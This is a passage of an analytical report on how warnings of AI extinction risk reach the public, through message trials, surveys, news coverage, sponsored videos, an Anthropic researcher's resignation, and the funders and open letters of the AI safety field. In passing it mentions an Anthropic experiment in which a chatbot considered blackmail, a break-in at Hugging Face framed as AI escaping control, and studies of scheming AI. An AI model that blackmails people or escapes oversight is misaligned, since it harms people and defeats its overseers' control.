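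More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured behavior as well as intentions. But this figure covers all participants, and the post doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab planned to compare eight groups. If it kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in signing rates could easily be due to chance.

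The post also says that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between topics, because nobody assigned people to be angry. Those who already wanted to act on AI may have been angrier to begin with.

Social Change Lab told potential funders that it wanted to produce evidence AI safety campaigners could use immediately. Its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, so a sceptic might question a trial that ranks environmental harm first. But registering the plan in advance makes it harder for researchers to favour the result they would like, and the low score for extinction is probably not the result that a group raising money from people worried about AI wanted.

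#### Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

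Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose ranks the messages clearly, but it can't show that any of them works, because someone who would never sign a petition still has to name a most compelling message. Without a comparison group that saw no messages, it is impossible to tell whether all six themes made people more willing to act or none did.

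Three messages per theme is also very few. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one odd message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average. Poor wording could also have lowered the extinction theme's score, although Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than how they presented it.

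The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, organisations that run or advise campaigns. They aren't hostile to the argument for extinction risk, which they say leading experts support. They think public pressure over jobs and children could lead to rules that also reduce the larger danger. They present the ranking as confirming this strategy, so they had some reason to hope for this result.

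The British and American studies had similar results for extinction, but different messages worked best in each. Job losses ranked first in the American study but well behind environmental harm in the British trial. The American study had no environmental theme, so these results don't quite contradict each other.

#### What people say and what they do

People can be wrong about what would persuade them. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial of advertisements shown to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that urgent instructions paired with pictures of floods worked better in the trial.

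The trial was about climate change, not AI, and clicking on an advertisement is a very small act. But the trial is a good reason to be cautious about the American ranking, which relies entirely on what people say would move them. People might click on an extinction message they call uncompelling, or approve of a message about children without acting on it.

The newest message tests are less rigorous. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the break-in at Hugging Face, and ending with catastrophes that humans might cause.

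This suggests that people may accept a warning of catastrophe more easily at the end of a message than at the beginning. But focus groups are small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear the same points in different orders. No randomised trial published since July seems to have tested whether the break-in makes warnings of extinction more persuasive.

### The survey at Harvard

All these messages were short. In March 2026, Nate Soares spent about an hour at Harvard presenting and defending the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of the physics department for 35, and took questions for 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

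About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. On average, they put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change. People who knew less about the subject moved more (the table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it):

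| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, but something about the evening probably changed people's minds, since little else could have done so within an hour. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded, even though the survey was anonymous. To separate these explanations, the organisers could have randomly assigned some of the audience to hear an equally confident speaker argue the opposite.

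Forty people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have stopped because the talk did not impress them. If none of the forty changed their minds, the average rise was about four points rather than about six. The audience also chose to attend, so the result is weak evidence about people who would have stayed at home.

The differences by familiarity are roughly what we would expect if arguments work best on people who haven't heard them. But the fall among experts is almost no evidence, because it comes from two people. In Field's randomised test on AI researchers, a vivid account of the near future got much the same response as an ordinary news article, though the test was too small to settle whether reading changes minds.

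The Harvard results are compatible with Social Change Lab's, because an hour of argument might persuade curious people that extinction is more likely, while a short text about extinction does little to make the general public act. Kestin and Soares found a rise from 93% to 96% in agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but they did not test whether anyone became more willing to act.

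### Why extinction might fail to mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They take all three from research on other topics, and their own study wasn't designed to test any of them.

They first suggest that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die tend to dismiss the reminder and hold more tightly to their existing beliefs. But after reading headlines about a catastrophe, Hoes and Gilardi's readers became somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause one. In the American ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about extinction, although both concern death on a huge scale.

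Trippenbach and colleagues themselves credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing public opinion. They explain its success by noting that many viewers remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it attributes the film's influence to familiarity rather than fear of death.

They also suggest that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months grows from 1 to 4 in the first year. A person who expects the same increase every year will guess that it reaches 10 after three years, but it will reach 64. Even highly educated people have made this mistake in experiments, and someone who makes it may well find a forecast of rapid AI progress absurd.

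No trial seems to have tested whether correcting the mistake makes warnings about AI more effective. Some of the AI researchers in Field's study evidently understood exponential growth but rejected a forecast because they thought it naively extended a trend that might level off. One compared it with expecting transistors to keep shrinking forever.

The last suggestion is that AI takeover has no connection with people's own lives. The psychological research behind this mainly shows that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which doesn't mean they worry only about themselves. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. reports that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Perhaps people need a personal connection to act rather than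 to worry, but in the British trial messages about environmental harm did better than messages about job losses, even though losing a job is a very personal harm.

The LessWrong post on Social Change Lab's trial suggests a different explanation, that a story where everyone dies has nobody to rescue. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment on a related idea, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than those that relied on statistics. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed the difference in concern to vividness. However, the experiment measured concern rather than action, and something else about the stories could have made them both vivid and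 worrying.

Another, simpler explanation is that people have less reason to sign a petition about something they think is unlikely, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones. People may also not know what a petition could achieve against a superintelligence, whereas they can picture a council refusing permission for a data centre.

A trial could help separate these explanations by giving everyone the same warning of extinction and randomly assigning each person an addition, such as a lesson on exponential growth, a story about one family, or a specific law to support. If only the proposed law led to more signatures, the main obstacle would probably be that people did not know what to do.

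## How news, films and online video present the danger

Outside the experiments, people come across warnings of extinction in news reports, films and online videos, where editors and producers, rather than researchers, decide what is available.

Media coverage can influence people in two ways. Agenda-setting means telling people what to think about. If a newspaper puts AI on its front page every day for a month, its readers may come to regard AI as important even if the stories leave them to form their own opinions. Framing means presenting an issue in a way that suggests what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. Two newspapers could both get every fact right about the break-in at Hugging Face, yet one might report it as a security failure that OpenAI should have caught sooner, while the other reports it as the moment machines began to escape control and calls for a halt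 to development.

Most studies of AI news count articles or sort them by subject, which shows what people could have read but not whether it changed their views. If stories about extinction and public concern about it both doubled in a year, the stories may have caused the concern, editors may have run more of them because worried readers clicked on them, or an event such as the break-in may have caused both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that headlines about catastrophe can shift beliefs a little, but not how much of anyone's worry came from the news.

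### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and mark which hopes and fears it expressed.

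Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, equivalent to fewer than 3% of the paragraphs, but as a share of articles about AI, such mentions more than tripled since the 1980s. The figures are rough, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear if at least one of the three readers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

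Fast and Horvitz treat the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. To support this, they cite a similar rise in talk of losing control of AI among Reddit users between 2010 and 2015. But the newspaper's writers and Reddit users could both have been reacting to the same events, such as the warnings Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave in those years.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, cover January 2022 to October 2024, which includes the launch of ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023. They collected 42,853 articles in English from news sites in 27 countries and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise any harms from AI that each article reported. It found harms in 16,312 of them. GPT-4o then sorted the harms into categories, and the researchers analysed the six that it recognised most reliably:

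| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | use of energy and water | 1.9% |

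About seven articles mentioned a societal harm for every one that mentioned an existential harm. The societal harms were not all present harms, since some were predictions that AI will take people's jobs. Fewer than 3% of all the articles, including those that reported no harm, mentioned existential risk.

GPT-4o made many mistakes. In each of the six categories it found at least 70% of the cases the researchers had found, but in some categories little more than 60% of its labels were right. The missed cases and false labels partly offset each other in the estimated shares. If GPT-4o missed 30% of the existential cases and 35% of those it counted were false, the true share would be about 6.7%.

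The choice of articles may matter more. The researchers collected only about a quarter of the articles they sought, largely because of paywalls and missing pages, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably under-represented. The count also gives an article with one sentence on extinction the same weight as one entirely about extinction.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same authors, examines American outlets more closely. Of the American articles that reported harms, 20% mentioned the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems. This category covers chatbots with weak safeguards as well as extinction, so the figure is not the share that mentioned extinction. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on ordinary faults such as weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and loss of control.

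The worldwide study found a similar but smaller difference, with existential risk mentioned in 9.1% of the articles reporting harms from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Yet American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023, and by September 2026 liberals were much more worried. Either coverage changed after 2024, or people's fears don't simply follow how often their side's news outlets mention the danger.

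Gloomy coverage of AI can also reflect gloomy news in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American stories about AI stress caution more than stories from elsewhere, but that the difference is much smaller after allowing for how negative the stories are. Stories can also stress caution without predicting extinction. In the worldwide study, existential risk came up less often in North America (6.7%) than in Europe (9.0%).

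#### What the coverage is about

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for the ideas people use to make sense of AI. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. A program mapped the words so that those used in similar ways were close together. The researchers then picked out and named clusters of neighbouring words.

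Anthis and colleagues called one cluster from Twitter "Existential Risk". It includes "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". A cluster from the newspapers combines "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and campaigns to stop something. Dozens of other clusters cover subjects such as vacuum cleaners, surgery, chips and racial bias. Newspapers gave relatively more space to devices and other components of AI, and Twitter gave more to social issues. The researchers warn that the clusters are only building blocks, which people combine in different ways. For example, an entrepreneur and a critic can both talk about chips, one to promise an industrial revolution and the other to warn of it.

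The researchers also carried out 57 interviews with 44 people who work with AI, some in 2021 and some in 2023. One of the main disagreements they identified was over whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Those who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, but not both. One man said he switches off completely when he hears words like "catastrophic". The researchers found their interviewees through LinkedIn events about AI, so the interviews are better evidence of what professionals think than of what newspaper readers think.

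Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings may lose their intended message as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" could shrink to "Superintelligence is coming", which might excite investors rather than restrain them. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the effects of any of these ideas.

### Whether the press spread panic or ignored a warning

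Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that AI doomsday stories flooded the media in 2023. Her examples include a Time magazine cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and a headline about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator". She thinks editors favour such stories because they attract readers. A Guardian writer said his paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its article on best-case ones.

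*Dream machine* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the media largely manufacture and sustain public panic about AI. It quotes the machine-learning professor Zachary Lipton, who called media coverage of AI "sensationalised crap".

Allaham and colleagues' figures don't support the claim that extinction dominated the coverage. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% of which concerned positive uses of AI. But the rest weren't necessarily about extinction, since a headline about students cheating with ChatGPT, for example, isn't positive either.

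Still, an average of 7% could hide a good deal:

- Coverage comes in bursts. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) found that fears about the end of civilisation appeared at intervals, around news events. If existential risk came up in 25% of harm-reporting articles during two months of 2023, the average for the other 32 months would still be about 6%.
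- People don't read every article equally. If 7 articles in 100 mention extinction and each has five times as many readers as the others, they account for about 27% of all reading. But the fivefold figure comes from one comparison at one newspaper, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The charge of panic therefore fits some famous headlines, and perhaps a few weeks of coverage in 2023, but it is a poor description of AI news as a whole.

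According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, argue that talk of an AI takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. Allaham and colleagues' study can't test this, because GPT-4o was so bad at recognising power-related harms that the researchers left that category out. However, about a quarter of the articles mentioned economic harms in general, more than three times as many as mentioned existential harms.

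An essay in the British magazine New Humanist warns that a moral panic about superintelligence could lead legislators to pass rushed laws that are hard to undo. The number of articles on the subject does little to confirm or refute this, since a few influential people can push through a bad law without much coverage.

#### Who gets quoted

Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters quote warnings without explaining where they come from. She says many come from effective altruism and the rationalist movement, an online community in which Yudkowsky is a leading figure, and that journalists rarely mention the billionaires who fund both. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work.

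These are good questions to ask of anyone whose word we have to take, including a company head who promises that AI will cure cancer, but the answers can't show that a warning is false.

It is also hard to check how often reporters leave this background out. Fast and Horvitz, Allaham and colleagues, and Anthis and colleagues all studied what articles said without counting whom they quoted. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism on British coverage. Its title, *An industry-led debate*, suggests that companies had the most influence then.

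#### The opposite complaint

People who fear extinction from AI tend to think the press neglected a serious warning for too long. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Figures for the New York Times support him up to about 2016. Until then, its readers seldom came across the idea of losing control of AI.

A newspaper can mention a danger rarely without dismissing it. In 2009 the Times reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. None of these studies recorded whether each article treated the danger as serious, doubtful or silly, so they can't show whether the press was dismissive. Sources may share the blame. Jacob Coxon said in September 2026 that senior people at AI companies played down their fears in public. If they did, reporters who quoted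 them accurately would have understated how worried they were.

### Science fiction

Many journalists think films have prepared people to fear AI. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for the technology site Ars Technica, told Weiss-Blatt that everyone grew up watching AI take over the world and so expects it to happen.

Researchers have measured how often AI and science fiction appear together, but this doesn't show that science fiction influences how people see AI. Anthis and colleagues found one cluster of words in newspapers about science-fiction books and another on Twitter about films such as *RoboCop*. They attribute the popular picture of AI as advanced and humanlike to decades of such films, but did not test this.

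Fast and Horvitz found that the New York Times linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, long before the sharp rise in concern about losing control. This is evidence against the idea that fear of AI simply follows fiction, but it is weak because people who saw *The Terminator* as teenagers may have started to worry only when chatbots became good. A better test would randomly assign people to watch either *The Terminator* or a thriller without robots, then ask them about AI a few weeks later.

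### Paid online video

Campaigners no longer depend on journalists to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about ten years to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Some groups now pay people who already have an audience on YouTube and TikTok.

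ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying other creators than through its own YouTube channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views in total. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, a popular science channel, got 1.8 million. One of its collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

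Other groups fund creators more broadly. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has paid for 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. That is a small sum for an organisation that, according to Freethink, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required 60% of what they made in that time to deal with AI's effects on society. Some of this work covers subjects other than extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly talks about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women.

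The Inquirer doesn't say who funds ControlAI, the kind of omission Weiss-Blatt complains about. It does name the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn as the most influential donors to the wider movement.

#### Objections to the videos

The Inquirer says that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. This is compatible with surveys in which the typical AI researcher gives extinction a 5% or 10% chance, because the survey questions aren't about the next year or two. A video that tells viewers they may die soon therefore goes well beyond what most researchers believe.

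Online video also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a change he based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The new title drew attention to the most frightening part of the research rather than the main result.

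Viewers may also assume that a presenter shares a sponsor's opinion. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he wants his audience to hear a range of views, and he leans towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Someone who trusts him could watch the episode and conclude that he is worried.

Merve Hickok, president of the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects that funding for both sides of the AI safety debate has polarised it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Unease about AI in general has grown, but Americans were no more worried about extinction in spring 2026 than in spring 2023, which would be surprising if the videos had had a large effect.

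The view counts show that paying creators is an effective way to reach people. But a view may last only a few seconds, and the counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years helping to train new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many of them express more fear in private than in the press.

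The story spread very quickly:

- By the next day, Evan Hubinger had publicly agreed with him from inside Anthropic, and the Wall Street Journal had run the story. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a personal newsletter, put the number of views at 104 million.
- Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* later gave a figure of more than 125 million.
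- Coxon gave interviews to CNN, Axios, WIRED and the Wall Street Journal.
- On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Both men called for a change of pace, but Coxon blamed two companies for gambling with people's lives and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. Amodei, who runs one of those companies, presented the pace as a problem for companies and governments to solve together.

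#### What the coverage left out

Coxon's claim was narrower than many of the headlines. NDTV titled its article *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, but his post reported what other people believe could happen. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He was worried about future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, which NDTV reported only far down its article.

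Some reports changed the facts or the framing:

- NDTV said that Coxon had left Anthropic after three years. Mint reports that he had been there for four months, and that the three years included his time at OpenAI. The mistake makes him seem to know more about Anthropic than he had time to learn.
- Coxon wrote that Anthropic was racing because it believed no one else would act responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quoted this, but introduced it by saying that the company wants to be first to build an "uncontrollable" AI.
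- The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quoted a reader who complained that Coxon had offered no solutions. It did not mention his suggestion of a temporary ban.

Mint's interview with Coxon includes details that help readers judge how far to trust him. He left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to make the company look powerful. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would as the pressure to win increased. His accusation of irresponsibility is therefore mainly a judgement about the race between AI companies.

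A study that counted articles would count each of these reports as a separate story about existential risk, although nearly all of them are based on the same short series of posts.

#### What the polls can say about it

In October the American radio programme Marketplace reported that concern about losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation". It attributed this to the break-in at Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation, and other insiders' high public estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

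It is much harder to say whether the warnings made people more afraid. Politico's poll began on 13 September, five days after Coxon's post and one day after Amodei's essay. We can't tell whether concern had risen without an answer to the same question from early September. YouGov's polls show a rise among liberals, but even if most of it came in the summer of 2026, people had by then also heard about the break-in, similar incidents at Anthropic and the reports that followed.

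A pollster who had asked the same question on 7 and 11 September could have ruled out most of the earlier events as causes of any change in the answers. But Hubinger's reply came so soon after Coxon's post that no poll could have separated their effects. Measuring the effect of the post alone would require a randomised experiment.

A real effect could also be too small for an ordinary poll to detect. Suppose one American adult in five heard about the resignation, and one in ten of those became newly worried about extinction as a result. About five million people would have changed their minds, but the national figure would rise by only two points, which is within the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people. We can't infer how many Americans heard about it from the 125 million views, because one person can account for several views and many of X's users live outside the United States.

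## How the concern spread among researchers, funders and companies

Long before Jacob Coxon's resignation made headlines, a small community of researchers and donors had been debating the danger online, paying people to study it and helping them get jobs at AI companies. The community's growth helps explain why so many people in the field take the risk of extinction seriously. It also affects how much weight an outsider should give to their agreement, though it doesn't settle whether they are right.

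### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, began studying this community with four colleagues. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had kept meeting a close-knit group of people with these ideas at AI events. When the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the community large sums, she wanted to see what effect the money would have. Their article, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

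The researchers started with the grants of Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, as Ahmed explained on a philosophy podcast, Overthink's *Episode 101*. They then analysed how the wider community recruits people and produces research. They concluded that people in AI safety form an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs, methods and policy aims. UC Santa Cruz (2025), announcing a talk by Ahmed, lists the four channels through which the community grows and produces knowledge:

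- Careers advice and web forums. Advisers steer students towards jobs that might reduce the risk, and forums such as LessWrong give them people to discuss it with.
- Forecasting. Members estimate when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is, and other members plan around the estimates. Someone who expects AGI in three years is unlikely to start a five-year doctorate.
- Research papers. Members often post their work online without peer review, and others build on it within days or weeks.
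- Prize competitions. Funders offer money for essays or research on questions they choose, which can attract people who had never worked on the subject.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these channels reinforce one another. They imagine a computer-science student who joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. The student goes to work on language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers from the community's forums. The student notices only later that one community has shaped all these decisions and also influences journalists and politicians.

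Much of this is ordinary, since cancer researchers also recruit students, give prizes and read one another's papers. The study did not compare AI safety with another field, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually good at reproducing its own beliefs. The researchers started with one donor's grants, so they were also likely to find people connected to that donor's movement, though some recipients had little to do with it. Ahmed said that certain computer-science professors used FTX money to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as just another grant.

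Ahmed is not neutral either. She said on the podcast that established institutions "so quickly fell for this hype". But her description of how the community works is close to what its own members and funders say.

### The donors who built the field

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the field to three overlapping groups. Transhumanists hope technology will let people move beyond the limits of human biology. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the LessWrong forum, try to reason more accurately and like to put numbers on their beliefs. Effective altruists look for the causes where money and work do the most good, and many came to think reducing the risk from AI was one of them.

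A few donors had a large influence from early on. The investor Peter Thiel was the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, which set out to build AGI. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and he, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory.

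The largest funder since then has been Open Philanthropy, which is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff report that it had granted $330 million for AI risk by 2023. The grants paid for fellowships, conferences, university research and new organisations, and included $30 million for OpenAI, which people in the field still argue about. Critics say the OpenAI grant helped the company speed up the race. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

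The AI fund of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 and another 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026, according to the funding platform Manifund. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives a much lower total of more than $205 million since January 2024, perhaps because the foundation lists many grants long after making them. Other donors are far smaller. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million (86%) was for AI.

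Donors can create a group of worried experts without persuading anyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 graduate students fear AI, and a donor offers 50 fellowships to study its dangers. If those 50 students take them, there will soon be 50 specialists in AI risk who all think the risk is serious. A donor who offered 50 fellowships for showing that AI is safe might produce an equally united group of optimists.

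Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). But the definition of safety included work on interpreting models and protecting them from misuse, so many of these papers may be unrelated to extinction.

### Whether the field is too closed

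Transformer argues that AI safety researchers have built a separate community in which they train, fund and publish one another. In Berkeley, San Francisco and London, many of them also share offices, houses and romantic partners. METR, whose investigations supply some of the best evidence about AI companies, has recruited from both those companies and the funders' circle. Transformer discloses a similar tie of its own, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

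People who know and depend on one another may be slow to notice shared mistakes. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with attempts to teach apes language about fifty years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. Someone who already expects an AI to plot against people may likewise see a plot in an ambiguous transcript.

Many people in the field share the concern. The AI safety workers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) listed too little independent thought among the community's mistakes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. This was a small pilot with a single reader, and the true share of papers with independent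 checks could be as high as 28%. It covered only alignment papers, so it can't show that other AI research is any better.

Researchers defend the way they publish mainly by saying it is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared with three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. The field was also partly forced into isolation, because until recently most academics considered it very fringe.

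These are good reasons to post work online before a journal accepts it, but they don't fully explain why some researchers avoid academic outlets. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities tend to give three reasons for doing so. They say they are too busy, which a concern for speed explains, but also that everyone they want to talk to already works with them and that they don't know how to write academic papers.

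In 2023 the main funder ran a prize contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament had found superforecasters far less worried than specialists. But the foundation's own staff judged the essays, so entrants with a very different outlook had to persuade the people they were criticising. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also asks other donors to enter the field, which would make the field less dependent on one foundation's opinions.

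AI safety's critics have their own small circles. Ahmed's article appeared in an issue of *First Monday* that collected papers their authors had struggled to publish elsewhere. The issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work, and that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the AI community. AI safety researchers also began publishing among themselves partly because the mainstream did not take them seriously. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) observes that people who work on ethics and people who work on alignment have often had little contact, so the two groups do little to correct each other.

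### What the open letters asked for

Open letters brought the concern out of this community and gave it famous names. The main ones before 2026 were these:

- In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and many leading academics signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute. They asked for more research into making AI robust and beneficial.
- In March 2023 Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed the same institute's pause letter. They asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
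- In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of professors in signing a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety. They asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be "a global priority".
- In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed a statement on superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute. They asked for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

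Signing a mild request shows less about a person's views than signing a strong one. Yann LeCun signed the 2015 letter, though he thinks fears of an AI takeover are misguided. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023, and so could someone who puts it at 50%.

That sentence was also easy for the company heads to sign, because it did not commit them to doing anything. None of the three signed the proposed ban in 2025. This does not show that they never meant the first statement, since someone who sincerely fears superintelligence could still oppose a ban, for example because he expects other countries to ignore it.

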